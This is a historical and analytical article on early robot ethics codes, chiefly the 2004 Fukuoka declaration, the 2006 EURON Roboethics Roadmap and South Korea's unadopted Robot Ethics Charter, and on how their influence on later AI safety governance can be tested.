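# Early robot ethics codes and their influence on AI safety governance

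## What robot ethics codes were and how influence can be shown

Robot ethics codes are written statements about how people should design, make and use robots, or about how robots themselves should behave. Roboticists, research funders and governments wrote the first of them between 2004 and 2011, mainly in Japan, Europe and South Korea. Most were soft law, meaning norms that no court or regulator enforces. Their writers were thinking of factory arms, surgical systems, robot toys and military drones. By December 2026, governments and companies had turned to large general-purpose AI models, and some of their rules for these models carry fines.

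A few ideas from the early robot ethics codes entered technical standards through people who helped write both. The main ones were that responsibility stays with people and that a machine should keep a record of what it did. These ideas also appear in European law, but it is harder to show that they came from the codes. Little in the safety commitments of the leading AI companies can be traced to the codes, and there is even less evidence that the codes changed how people built or used robots.

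Those company commitments are part of AI safety governance, which consists of the commitments, standards and laws meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. AI ethics is broader and also covers matters such as privacy and discrimination, though a single text can address both, as the European Union's AI Act does. Much of AI safety governance concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The typical company document is a safety framework, a published account of which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them.

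### Roboethics, machine ethics and Asimov's laws

The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. In "Runaround", a 1942 short story, Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws in order of priority. A robot may not injure a person or stand by while a person comes to harm. It must obey people, unless that would break the first law. It must protect itself, unless that would break either of the first two. Asimov later added a law about harm to humanity.

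Early codes repeatedly discussed Asimov's laws, usually to explain why the laws were inadequate. A robot could comply only if it could recognise a person, foresee an injury and judge whether an order would lead to one, and no robot of 2004 could do that reliably. Another problem was the choice of duty-holder, the person or organisation that a rule requires to act. Asimov's laws bind the robot and place no duties on its manufacturer, programmer or owner. In the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, the Italian roboticist Veruggio (2006) printed the laws and then asked whether roboethics is the ethics of robots or of the scientists who build them. He and more than 50 contributors chose the scientists, along with manufacturers and users.

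Roboethics usually means the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word in 2002, according to *Roboethics*, a guide to the field from IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona. Veruggio (2008), also titled *Roboethics*, gives the date as 2001/2002 and places the first public discussion at a 2004 symposium in Sanremo.

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral rules or moral reasoning into machines. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, base their case for it on autonomy. Someone has to steer an ordinary vacuum cleaner, but a robot vacuum moves around the room alone, and supervising its every move would remove the benefit of having it. They conclude that machines that can hurt or wrong people must have ethical safeguards built in. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, had already described a program that, in one limited domain,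 derived an ethical principle from examples of correct judgments and used it to guide its own behaviour.

The example of a care robot shows how machine ethics and roboethics can raise different problems about the same machine. In a demonstration video, the robot asks a woman to show it her empty pillbox and lectures her on taking her medicine, while a relative watches over the internet, possibly without her knowledge. When she has guests and sends the robot away, it tells her that she no longer loves it. In machine ethics, the task is to give the robot a way to weigh her health against her autonomy. Roboethics would start with the company's conduct, including who wrote that line and who asked her about the camera.

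The boundary is not always sharp. Anderson and Anderson describe the philosopher James Moor's distinction between "explicit" ethical agents, which would calculate the right action for themselves, and "implicit" ones, which behave acceptably because their designers arranged it. A cash machine that does not cheat its customers is an implicit agent. The machine behaves well, but engineers did the moral reasoning, and a regulator who finds a fault knows whom to contact. Most safety requirements in standards and laws work this way. Some people in machine ethics also prefer this approach because they are uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all.

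IRI adds a third, more speculative strand on robot rights and the protection of human interests if general AI emerges, and describes the technology as still far from reality. The main concern of today's AI safety governance was therefore marginal in roboethics. Veruggio and Operto (2006) explain in *Roboethics* that the Roadmap covered only about the next decade. This matters for tracing influence because a modern text about keeping control of very capable AI may use the vocabulary of robot ethics while drawing its ideas from elsewhere.

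### Kinds of document and who can enforce them

The documents differ a good deal in force. The table runs from the weakest type to the strongest.

| Type | What it contains | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Shared beliefs, hopes or intentions | Usually nobody |
| Roadmap | A survey of problems and of the research they call for | Nobody, though a funder may use it in awarding grants |
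| Charter | Duties or rights in formal language | Nobody, unless a law or a founding treaty stands behind it |
| Principles | Short rules of conduct | The body that issues them, over its own members or grant-holders, if it chooses to |
| Technical standard | A requirement in a form that an inspector can check a product or process against | Customers through contracts, certifiers by refusing a certificate, regulators where a law relies on the standard |
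| Law | Binding duties | Courts and regulators, through orders or penalties |

The ranking holds for the robot documents, but a document's name alone does not reliably show how prescriptive it is. Veruggio took his definitions from a survey of scientific codes that Kathinka Evers wrote for the European Commission. Under those definitions, a declaration can be weakly or strongly prescriptive. A United Nations declaration may bind states that have accepted it, although lawyers dispute this. The meaning of "charter" varies even more. The Charter of the United Nations has legal character and, in principle, sanctions, but neither the robot charter that South Korea announced in 2007 nor the one that the European Parliament proposed in 2017 had any sanctions.

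Some authors deliberately chose a weak form. Veruggio and Operto write that the Roadmap could not be a declaration of principles because the meeting that produced it lacked the standing to issue one. In *Model behaviour*, Veruggio welcomed the news that South Korea was drafting an ethical charter for robots but expected slow progress. He wrote that a charter should contain answers, and that roboethics was still working out its questions.

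Professional codes, a form of principles much older than robot ethics, show that enforcement can depend on something outside the text. *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022) traces them to 1912, when the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted principles of professional conduct, and to 1966, when the Association for Computing Machinery, the American computer scientists' society, adopted guidelines. Where engineers need a licence to practise, a licensing board can take it away. But the electrical and telephone industries in the United States won an exemption from the licence requirement. Müller suggests that this may have had a lasting effect on computer science, whose practitioners mostly do not consider themselves bound by the engineers' ethos. If he is right, codes for robots and AI often applied to people who had no licence to lose.

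### Three tests of influence

Similarity between two texts is weak evidence that one influenced the other. The historian of political thought Quentin Skinner (1969) made the classic case for caution in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*. He warned that historians who are reminded of an earlier argument when reading a later one may wrongly suppose that the later writer meant to refer to it. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer whom modern commentators debated as a possible founder of the separation of powers. The passage they debated came from Aristotle's *Politics*, and the debate over the separation of powers began centuries after Marsilius died.

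Skinner's own strict conditions for influence require that the later author knew the earlier work, could not have found the idea elsewhere and could not have reached it independently. He conceded that the last condition is very hard to satisfy. Hyrkkänen's (1983) Finnish critique of the whole method, *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, went further and held that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove.

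Policy documents are a somewhat easier case than philosophers. They have dates, footnotes, drafts and lists of committee members. Proof in Skinner's sense will still be rare, but three tests can separate good evidence from a mere resemblance:

1. Citation: the later text cites the earlier one.
2. Carrier: a person or institution took part in both documents and could have brought ideas across.
3. Distinctive match: the texts share unusual wording or an unusual requirement, and no common source, meaning an older text from which both borrowed, explains it.

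A citation, a carrier or a distinctive match can each mislead on its own. Authors cite documents out of courtesy or to show that they have done their reading, and a citation in a preamble may have no bearing on the rules that follow. A carrier, such as an expert who sits on two committees, shows only an opportunity for influence, since that expert may lose every argument on the second committee. A distinctive match is the strongest evidence of the three, provided a thorough search finds no common source. The lack of a citation is weak evidence against influence when the later text is a statute, because legislators seldom credit their sources. The strongest cases combine a distinctive match with a citation or a carrier.

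Two codes can easily resemble each other without one having influenced the other. Suppose that a hospital association in Portugal writes in 2010 that a nurse must always be able to stop a care robot by hand. Eight years later, a port authority in Korea writes nearly the same sentence about dock workers and automated cranes. Nobody at the port has heard of the hospital code; both groups adapted the emergency-stop rule that has applied to factory machinery for decades. But if both texts also required the machine to log the name of whoever stopped it and send that log to an outside inspector within a day, and no machinery rule contained anything similar, copying would be the better explanation. It would then be worth checking whether a consultant had worked for both.

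Robot codes and later AI texts can draw on the same older sources, which makes the codes' influence hard to show. Veruggio lists dozens of texts behind the Roadmap, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights of 2000. His principles for roboethics include "Non-Discrimination and Non-Stigmatization", which is also the title of an article in the bioethics declaration that UNESCO adopted in October 2005. He cites that declaration by name, so both citation and wording support its influence on the Roadmap. These older sources also weaken claims for the Roadmap's own influence, because a 2019 AI text that speaks of human dignity, privacy and non-discrimination could have taken all three from human rights law or bioethics rather than from a document about robots.

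### Influence on documents and effect on conduct

A code can shape later documents without changing what people do. Committees can copy its principles into new texts while laboratories carry on as before. A code can also change behavior without leaving evidence, for example when an engineer drops a project after reading it and never records why.

The three tests apply to influence on documents, where the evidence is the documents themselves and their writers' records. Showing an effect on conduct requires evidence of behaviour, at a minimum what the duty-holders did before and after the code. A comparison with similar people or firms that never adopted the code is better, because much else changes in the meantime. Suppose a robot maker fits an event recorder, a device that stores what the machine sensed, decided and did, two years after a code recommended one. The code may be the reason,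 but it is just as possible that an insurer demanded the recorder or that the maker's engineers wanted the data for debugging. If competitors outside the code's reach fitted recorders in the same year, the code probably made little difference. A company's announcement that it has adopted a set of principles shows only that it has adopted them, so the researchers who have tested voluntary codes had to look at decisions and practices instead.

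Binding law makes a code's influence harder to show. When a legislature takes a requirement from a code and a regulator enforces it, any change in conduct is an effect of the law. The case for also crediting the code is only as strong as the evidence that the legislature took the requirement from it.

### The main documents, 2004 to 2026

- 2004: World Robot Declaration, Fukuoka, Japan (declaration)
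- 2006: Roboethics Roadmap, European Robotics Research Network, or EURON (roadmap)
- 2007: Robot Ethics Charter, South Korea (charter, announced but never adopted)
- 2010: Principles of Robotics, from a workshop of two British research councils (principles)
- 2014: ISO 13482, on the safety of personal care robots (technical standard)
- 2014: Guidelines on Regulating Robotics, from the EU-funded RoboLaw project (advice to legislators)
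- 2016: BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots (technical standard)
- 2017: Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference of AI researchers in California (principles)
- 2017: European Parliament resolution on civil law rules for robotics, with a Charter on Robotics in its annex (non-binding resolution)
- 2019: *Ethically Aligned Design*, first edition, from the engineers' association IEEE (principles and recommendations)
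- 2019: Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, from an expert group of the European Commission (principles)
- 2019: AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states (principles)
- 2021: Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, UNESCO (non-binding recommendation)
- 2021: IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems (technical standard)
- 2023: Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, from governments meeting in Britain (declaration)
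- 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from AI companies at a summit in Seoul (voluntary pledge)
- 2024: AI Act, European Union (law)
- 2025: General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, European Union (voluntary code that supports the AI Act)
- 2025: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, California (law)
- 2026: Digital Omnibus on AI, European Union (law amending the AI Act)

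## 2004 to 2006: the Fukuoka declaration and the European Roboethics Roadmap

The first symposium on roboethics met in Sanremo, Italy, in late January and early February 2004. The School of Robotics in Genoa organised it and invited philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists to join robot engineers. Roboticists had already touched on the subject in Tokyo in 2001, at an Italian-Japanese workshop on humanoid robots, and in 2002 José María Galván gave a paper on "techno-ethics" at a workshop of ICRA, a large international robotics conference. Veruggio lists both among the Roadmap's forerunners, along with the Sanremo symposium, where the name "roboethics" was officially introduced. He drew heavily on bioethics and liked the name partly because it recalled that field.

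Also in 2004, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society set up a technical committee on roboethics. The committee ran a workshop at the 2005 ICRA conference in Barcelona, which gave the Italian organisers a foothold in an international professional body.

The World Robot Declaration appeared in Fukuoka, Japan, on 25 February 2004, a few weeks after Sanremo. Veruggio's chronology lists both events but does not link them, and they were so close together that one probably did not prompt the other. Fukuoka is better treated as a separate, Japanese beginning. The declaration reached the European text through Veruggio, who quotes it twice in the Roadmap and lists the Fukuoka fair of 2004 among his sources of background material.

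In 2005 EURON, a network that coordinated robotics research and training in Europe, funded a project to draw up the first roadmap for roboethics. The School of Robotics coordinated it, and the participants met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The organisers had chosen them for their part in earlier events on the ethics of technology and robots, their "cross-cultural attitude" and their interest in applied ethics. The chairs of the IEEE committee held a separate meeting that week. Veruggio dated the project's 42-page document July 2006 and marked it "restricted circulation".

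The link between the Sanremo and Genoa meetings is well documented. They had the same organiser, and the Sanremo papers were among the Roadmap's sources. But the method of selection gave engineers who saw no ethical side to their work little chance of an invitation, and they were the people a code would most need to reach.

In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a conference paper that summarised the project, Veruggio credits the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui with identifying three attitudes among roboticists. Some regarded their work as strictly technical and felt no social or moral responsibility for it. Others judged conduct as good or bad by existing values, such as helping elderly people. A third group worried about global, long-term questions such as the technological gap between rich and poor countries, and wondered whether rich countries should develop robotics differently so that poor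 ones would benefit more. In AI safety, "long-term" usually refers to very capable future machines, but these roboticists were thinking about inequality. Veruggio gives no figures for how common each attitude was.

### Promises in Fukuoka and problems in Genoa

Veruggio quotes three expectations from the Fukuoka declaration, all of which are predictions about machines. Next-generation robots "will be partners that coexist with human beings", will assist people both physically and psychologically, and will contribute to a safe and peaceful society. These predictions impose no duties, so if robots made society less peaceful, the declaration would have been wrong, but no manufacturer would have breached it.

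The Fukuoka declaration promised that robots would give psychological assistance and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. The Genoa participants looked at similar machines and listed what could go wrong. They expected unhealthy attachment, disturbed behaviour in children, panic, and a feeling of subordination to robots, and they wanted someone to monitor the mental health of lonely people in automated homes. They also warned of hackers, terrorists who convert civilian robots, and humanoids as "an extraordinary tool used to control human beings". They thought this last danger would arrive well before any robot became a conscious agent.

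The contrast has limits, since the Roadmap lists benefits as well as problems for each of its eight fields, and one of its recommendations is to promote the "spirit" of the Fukuoka declaration among robot scientists. Veruggio thought that attitudes to machines varied by culture. He wrote that European literature is full of rebellious automata, whereas machines in Japanese mythology are always friendly to humanity, but he gave no source for this very broad generalisation. The two occasions may explain as much of the difference in tone, since the declaration came from a robot fair and the Roadmap from a workshop of people interested in applied ethics.

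### A ten-year horizon and a human target

Veruggio and his more than 50 contributors considered only problems they could foresee within about ten years, whereas EURON's main research roadmap, which included the ethics project, covered the next 20 years.

Because of its shorter horizon, the European Roboethics Roadmap set some questions aside as premature. It only hinted at the possibility of robots developing consciousness, free will, emotions or a sense of dignity. It did not examine whether people should avoid treating robots as slaves, or whether robots deserve the rights and respect due to human workers.

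The Roadmap also describes four views of what a robot is, without choosing among them. In the simplest view, robots are only machines, and roboethics is a branch of engineering ethics. Galván held that robots have an ethical dimension because technology is part of what distinguishes humans from animals. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that an artificial agent without a mind can still act for good or evil, and so count as a moral agent. J. Storrs Hall expected robots to become a new species that would surpass people morally as well as intellectually.

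The Roadmap addressed designers, manufacturers and users. It answered proposals to build moral values into machines partly by arguing that there would be no basis for putting artificial ethics into a robot's control system until roboethics had taken root in society. This is a reasonable point, since someone has to choose the values a machine would apply. But it is also a reason to postpone machine ethics, and the Roadmap contains no test for when society would be ready.

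The Roadmap set consciousness aside but still addressed loss of control, using an argument in its chapter on humanoids that needs no assumptions about machine minds. Designers build their own idea of intelligence into a robot's control software, and the robot then learns from its surroundings and the effects of its own actions. As it learns, it comes to behave in ways its designers cannot always predict, and greater autonomy makes this more likely. The Roadmap concluded that people would soon live alongside robots with self-knowledge and autonomy "in the engineering meaning of these words". This argument is the part of the document closest to modern concerns about AI systems that act outside their developers' intentions, and it led to the document's most concrete proposals.

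### Five requests to standards committees

At the end of the humanoids chapter, the contributors proposed working groups inside standards committees. The groups were to study whether international technical or legal rules for commercial robots were possible in five areas:

- **Safety:** operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when correct behaviour is not guaranteed.
- **Security:** hardware and software keys should prevent inappropriate or illegal use.
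- **Traceability:** robots should have something like an aircraft's black box to document their behaviour.
- **Identifiability:** robots should have serial and identification numbers, as cars do.
- **Privacy:** encryption and passwords should protect sensitive data that a robot needs for its tasks or collects while doing them.

Four of the five address problems that the same chapter lists, such as unpredictable behaviour and hostile takeover. Privacy has no direct counterpart in that list, although it comes up repeatedly elsewhere in the document.

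The measures would be most useful in combination. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a visitor in a hospital corridor. Investigators use the serial number to find the maker and the owner. The event recorder shows whether the robot failed to detect the visitor or detected her and misjudged her path. The security keys narrow down who could have altered its software. The hospital can restrict its other robots to empty corridors until it knows the cause.

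The same example shows where the proposals were incomplete. A recorder good enough to explain the accident might also hold pictures of patients. The Roadmap lists "Privacy vs. traceability of actions" as an ethical issue, but encryption settles only part of this conflict. Someone must still decide who holds the key, how long the data are kept and who may demand to see them. In aviation, the law requires airliners to carry recorders and gives accident investigators access to them. The Roadmap makes the comparison with aircraft but proposes no equivalent law or investigator for robots.

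The wording on autonomy leaves a similar gap. If a robot learns as it works, it may never be possible to guarantee that it will behave correctly. A strict reading of the request would then require that operators always be able to restrict a learning robot, while a loose reading would let the manufacturer decide when its guarantee had lapsed. A standards committee would have had to choose between these readings before an inspector could check compliance.

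Even if a committee had accepted the whole list, the immediate result would have been a study of possible rules. Rules on logging and human oversight later entered EU law, but their resemblance to the Genoa list is not enough to show a connection. The black box came from aircraft and the identification number from cars, so a later legislator could have borrowed either idea directly from those sources.

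### Weaker advice on weapons

Veruggio explained that military robots, and their possible use against populations without such technology, were urgent enough to deserve a dedicated investigation. The military chapter covers autonomous tanks, intelligent bombs, unmanned aircraft, humanoid soldiers and exoskeletons. The benefits it lists include fewer deaths in the army that has the robots and "unemotional behaviour, potentially more ethical than humans". The problems include robots that cannot cope with the complexity of a hostile setting, unpredictable behaviour, and uncertainty over who is liable for crimes.

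The recommendations are modest by comparison. The contributors asked for public debate on the problems facing democracies, more critical thinking among scientists in military research, and working groups inside existing organisations on compliance with international regulations. They did not ask for human approval of each attack or a ban on any type of weapon. Their request to limit autonomy, as worded, covered commercial robots but not armed ones.

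The Roadmap gives no reason for this restraint. The group did not issue a declaration of principles because it lacked the standing to do so, and this might also explain why it proposed no ban, but it still proposed technical features for civilian machines. Another possible explanation is that the participants disagreed, since the Roadmap includes both the claim that robots may fight more ethically than people and the warning that their behaviour is unpredictable.

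Advice in the Roadmap's other chapters varied in quality. The Roadmap recommended retraining for workers displaced by industrial robots, better fault-tolerance standards for networked robots, and a joint committee with bioethicists for medical robots. It also called for psychologists to monitor the effects of robot toys on children, and for consumer organisations to monitor the safety and privacy of robot products. It lists "assignment of liability for misbehaviours or crimes" among the problems of home, networked and military robots, but none of its recommendations deals with this serious problem. Records and serial numbers would help a court find out what happened, but would not settle whether the owner, the manufacturer or the programmer should pay.

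### Thirteen principles and their source

The Roadmap lists 13 "principles to be followed in Roboethics" near the front, with no source beside them. Elsewhere Veruggio twice cites UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights*, which governments had adopted in October 2005. The table compares his principles, in their original order, with the declaration's article headings.

| Principle in the Roadmap | Article heading in UNESCO's declaration | Wording |
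|---|---|---|
| Human Dignity and Human Rights | 3: Human dignity and human rights | Same |
| Equality, Justice and Equity | 10: Equality, justice and equity | Same |
| Benefit and Harm | 4: Benefit and harm | Same |
| Respect for Cultural Diversity and Pluralism | 12: Respect for cultural diversity and pluralism | Same |
| Non-Discrimination and Non-Stigmatization | 11: Non-discrimination and non-stigmatization | Same |
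| Autonomy and Individual Responsibility | 5: Autonomy and individual responsibility | Same |
| Informed Consent | 6: Consent | Different |
| Privacy | 9: Privacy and confidentiality | Half of the heading |
| Confidentiality | 9: Privacy and confidentiality | Half of the heading |
| Solidarity and Cooperation | 13: Solidarity and cooperation | Same |
| Social Responsibility | 14: Social responsibility and health | Different |
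| Sharing of Benefits | 15: Sharing of benefits | Same |
| Responsibility towards the Biosphere | 17: Protection of the environment, the biosphere and biodiversity | Different |

Eight of the Roadmap's principles match a UNESCO heading word for word, apart from capital letters, and two more come from splitting a single heading. Two groups are unlikely to arrive independently at "Benefit and Harm" and "Non-Discrimination and Non-Stigmatization" as part of such similar lists, though they might both choose "human dignity" or "privacy". Together with the citations, this is good evidence that the Roadmap borrowed from UNESCO.

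The three headings that differ suggest that Veruggio's list was based on an early draft of the declaration. Michael Kirby, the Australian judge who chaired the drafting group, describes the January 2005 draft in *The UNESCO Bioethics Declaration* (2005). That draft had a principle of "social responsibility" and an obligation to show "responsibility towards the biosphere". Governments then objected. A US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2005), an archive on a New Zealand news site, reports that the American representative asked at a meeting in May what responsibility to the biosphere meant and warned of "undefined duties". Australia feared that the word "responsibility" might create legal rights for the next generation. A cable in the same archive on the final talks in June reports that the US delegation succeeded in removing a "special responsibility" of human beings for the environment.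 The adopted article refers only to their "role" in protecting it, while Veruggio's list still has "Responsibility".

A later chapter of the Roadmap points the same way. Under the title "Conditions for Implementation", Veruggio names eight things that help a code to take effect:

- freedom to make decisions according to accepted values
- honesty and integrity
- transparent processes
- periodic review
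- help from ethics committees
- public debate
- assessment, management and prevention of risk
- comparison of practice across countries

He adds that nobody can implement a regulation without at least some of them. All eight have counterparts in Articles 18 to 21 of the declaration, but UNESCO titled that part "Application of the principles". Kirby had described a series of articles on "the conditions for the implementation of the principles", but according to the June cable, the negotiators removed the concept of implementation.

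The borrowed draft was probably older than late June 2005. *Towards a Declaration on Universal Norms on Bioethics* (Maurice, 2005) reposted the draft of 24 June on a blog, and that draft already had the final version's headings for consent, health and the biosphere. Earlier drafts were easy to find because UNESCO's bioethics staff had posted them on the web as the work went on. Veruggio's use of one is inferred from the wording, but it would explain why he cited a declaration of October 2005 and printed phrases that its negotiators had removed months before.

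It may also explain some of the gaps. Three of UNESCO's articles have no counterpart among the 13 principles: those on people who cannot consent, on human vulnerability and personal integrity, and on future generations. The first two would have suited a document about robots for frail old people and small children. If they were not separate articles in the draft that Veruggio used, his list lacks them only because of when he wrote it.

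The Roadmap took UNESCO's headings without the text below them. UNESCO's article on consent requires a person's prior, free and informed agreement to a medical intervention and lets the person withdraw it at any time without disadvantage. The Roadmap includes only the words "Informed Consent". For a care robot with a camera, it does not specify whether the patient's agreement is enough or whether each visitor must agree too, or what the robot should do if someone refuses.

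Kirby had foreseen this kind of difficulty. His group tied its principles to particular "decisions" and "practices" so that readers would know who had to act and when. He warned that general principles in the passive voice leave it unclear who must act, and he gave the phrase "should be fully respected", applied to human rights, as an example of the style his group had rejected. An introductory sentence in the adopted declaration still refers to decisions and practices, but governments moved the text towards the style Kirby opposed, and Article 3 states that human rights "are to be fully respected". The Roadmap's bare headings went further in the same direction.

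The European Roboethics Roadmap took some of its content from sources other than UNESCO, including its advice that professionals follow the precautionary principle. Under this principle, people guard against a threatened harm before science has fully established the causes. According to the cable, the US delegation had replaced a version of it in UNESCO's draft with milder language on managing risk. Veruggio took his wording of the principle from the Wingspread Statement of 1998 and also referred to the 1992 Rio conference and a European Commission paper of 2000. He added the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini's caution that precaution should not paralyse science.

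A later AI document could have taken such principles directly from UNESCO, so it is better to look for the Roadmap's own influence in the five requests to standards committees. Only the one on privacy has a parallel in UNESCO's bioethics declaration, though some of the five have older precedents in aviation and motoring.

### No one to carry it out

The Roadmap closes with four recommendations. Its authors wanted to:

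- bring roboethics before the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission
- build a community across disciplines and cultures, on the model of bioethics committees
- open a special interest group on the subject inside EURON
- encourage popular discussion

All four recommendations would have widened the discussion, but none was a request for legislation or for manufacturers to change their products. The European Group on Ethics did not issue a statement on AI and robotics until 2018.

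Some of the field-by-field advice names a kind of actor, such as psychologists or environmental organisations, but the Roadmap did not require any particular organisation to do anything. It also had no budget for the work it proposed, no deadline and no arrangement for checking progress. Veruggio listed periodic review among the conditions for implementation but set no date for reviewing the Roadmap. He called it a first release and an "Open Work", and hoped that parliaments, laboratories, industry, schools and the mass media would help to develop it.

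Veruggio described a stronger mechanism, already in use, in the same document. The EU's research programme required every grant applicant to explain the ethical issues that their project raised, and the European Commission reviewed the ethics of sensitive proposals. The Genoa group could have proposed that the Commission ask robotics applicants about the problems listed in the Roadmap. A laboratory that wanted money to build a home robot would then have had to state how it would limit the machine's autonomy and protect the data it collected. The four final recommendations do not mention the grant procedure.

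The European Roboethics Roadmap was written with little apparent outside pressure for anything firmer. Veruggio wrote that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet faced practical ethical cases or dramatic situations. He wanted roboticists to settle their ethics before a disaster forced them to, as Hiroshima had forced nuclear physicists. The absence of such cases was a good reason to start early, but it also meant that no regulator or insurer was waiting for the results. Because nobody recorded what laboratories and manufacturers were doing in 2006 or checked on them afterwards, the project left no evidence of whether any of them changed their practice.

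In 2012, four years before the Roadmap's ten-year horizon ended, companies and research institutes founded the Brussels association euRobotics. It succeeded both EURON and EUROP, the industry's technology platform.

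## 2007 onwards: South Korea's unadopted Robot Ethics Charter

The Genoa group had no government backing, but in March 2007 South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced that it would write a Robot Ethics Charter and finish it within the year. According to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007), the ministry planned to cover robot development, ethical limits, user conduct, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. In a statement quoted in the Journal of Korean Electronics' *Robot Ethics Charter Due* (2007), the ministry said intelligent service robots "could become a part of daily life" in the future.

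The charter was also industrial policy. South Korea had the world's sixth-largest robot market, and the government wanted its robot industry to be among the top three by 2013. Sim Hag-Bong, who ran the ministry's robot division, presented the charter as a sign of its determination to "secure the upper hand" in service robots, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Dawn's *S. Korea on way to becoming full-fledged robot producer*. Kim Dae-Won, the Myongji University professor who led the drafting, told the agency he wanted humans and robots to coexist and did not want to restrict robotics. A manager at the manufacturers' association did not oppose a charter but said the industry needed practical guidelines more than a broad, non-binding declaration.

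Press reports differ on the size of the drafting team. The Future of Things' *South Korea Drafting Robotic Laws* (2007) gave it five members, including futurists and a science fiction writer. In May, Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) described a task force of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists. Twelve is better supported, because Agence France-Presse also gave that figure in a later report based on an interview with Kim. The ministry may have started with five people and added more, but none of these reports explains the difference.

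The ministry first promised to release the charter by the end of 2007. In May, Reuters reported that it would appear online in early June and that the government planned to print it in elementary school textbooks. By late summer, the release was again planned for the end of the year.

South Korea never adopted the charter, although many people believe it did. The mistake dates back to 2007, when *Robots face the law in South Korea*, a note in the journal *Industrial Robot*, reported that the government "has drawn up a new set of rules" for robots. Only a draft existed, and Park, Cho and Lim (2024), in *A Tough Balancing Act*, found that it was still a draft 17 years later, with no formal plan for adoption.

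### What the draft covered

According to Dawn, the drafters' main concerns were keeping robots under human control, preventing their illegal use, protecting the data they acquire, and making each machine identifiable and traceable. Reuters adds that the charter would protect robots from abuse by people. This aim went further than the European Roboethics Roadmap, which had set aside the question of what people owe to robots.

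Several reporters expected the charter to follow Asimov's laws, which would have made it a code for machines, but Kim said that "robot ethics are part of human ethics". Consistent with this, the statute that later provided for the charter defines it as a code of conduct for the people who develop, manufacture and use robots. The field's term for this is roboethics, though the charter's publicity borrowed some science fiction.

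Hwang and Park (2020), in *The Threat of AI and Our Response*, treat the 2007 text as a draft of seven chapters and compare it with six later Korean codes. They found provisions on human dignity and the use of data in chapters 2 and 5, on human control and the permitted purposes of robots in chapter 4, and on responsibility in chapter 7. They found nothing on discrimination, explaining how an algorithm works or preparing for malfunctions. The lack of provisions on malfunctions is surprising because the document covered robots that would operate in people's homes.

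The charter did not cover military robots. Kim said they needed separate rules because legal liability might create difficulties for manufacturers. South Korea had unveiled a sentry robot with a machine gun the year before, for eventual use on the border with North Korea. Hwang and Park list limits on using machines to injure or kill people among the draft's topics, but by Kim's account those limits would not have applied to the robots South Korea was arming.

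The Korean list has a counterpart for each of the five requests that the Roadmap made to standards committees in July 2006, from limits on autonomy to data protection. One match is less certain, because "traced" could mean finding a robot's owner rather than using a black box. Each idea had older sources, but chance is a less likely explanation for all five appearing together within about a year.

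Ideas could also have spread through ICRA, the robotics conference where the IEEE's roboethics committee held a workshop in 2005. Park and colleagues cite a paper on establishing the Korean charter that H. B. Shim contributed to the 2007 conference. Shim was almost certainly the ministry official whom Agence France-Presse called Sim Hag-Bong. There is no sign that he worked on the Roadmap, so this contact does not establish that he brought its ideas into the charter. The Roadmap probably influenced the Korean draft, but the comparison depends on a reporter's one-sentence summary rather than the draft's own wording.

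### A law with a place for the charter

The charter was drafted before it had a legal basis. South Korea promulgated the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* on 28 March 2008, and it took effect six months later. Under Article 18, the government "may" enact and promulgate a charter on intelligent robot ethics, with no deadline for doing so.

Lawmakers nevertheless made several provisions for the unadopted charter. The act requires the government to write a plan for the robot industry every five years that includes putting the charter into practice. It also created a state institute to promote the industry and to implement and publicise the charter. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2024) lists the articles of the decree that fills in the act's details, including one on the charter's content and another on the membership of a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee.

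None of this obliged robot makers to do anything. The act's penalties were for other offenses. In the version in force in 2016, a firm that wrongly called itself an "intelligent robot investment company" could be fined up to 10 million won, and the person responsible could be imprisoned for up to a year. The act had no penalty for ignoring the charter, so adopting the charter would not by itself have made it binding.

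The act was due to expire on 30 June 2018. As the date approached, a group of scholars tried to use public interest in new technology to revive the charter and released a revised draft. They presented it in London the following year at a conference on robot ethics and standards. The National Assembly extended the act to 30 June 2028, but the government did not adopt either version of the charter.

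The finding by Park and colleagues in 2024 is the latest firm evidence of the charter's status. Article 18 was still in the act after an October 2025 amendment (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025), but that proves little because the article would remain whether or not the government had used it. The charter was therefore probably still unadopted in December 2026.

### Why the government never adopted it

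Park and colleagues offer several explanations, including that most Korean robots worked in factories, so the public seldom met them and felt no need for rules. In 2022, industrial robots brought in 2,974.7 billion won and service robots 982.3 billion, about a quarter of the combined total. These figures are consistent with the explanation, though they measure sales rather than the number of robots and come 15 years after the draft. The ministry had written the charter expecting homes to be full of robots by 2020 at the latest, which did not happen.

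The National Assembly legislated once delivery machines and other mobile robots began to use public space, which supports the point about public contact. Digital Policy Alert's *Partial Amendment Bill for the Intelligent Robot Development and Distribution Promotion Act* records an amendment, in force since 17 November 2023, that set operating conditions for outdoor mobile robots. The act now has articles on safety certification for these robots and on compulsory insurance. Lawmakers chose rules that an inspector can check and did not ask for the charter at the same time.

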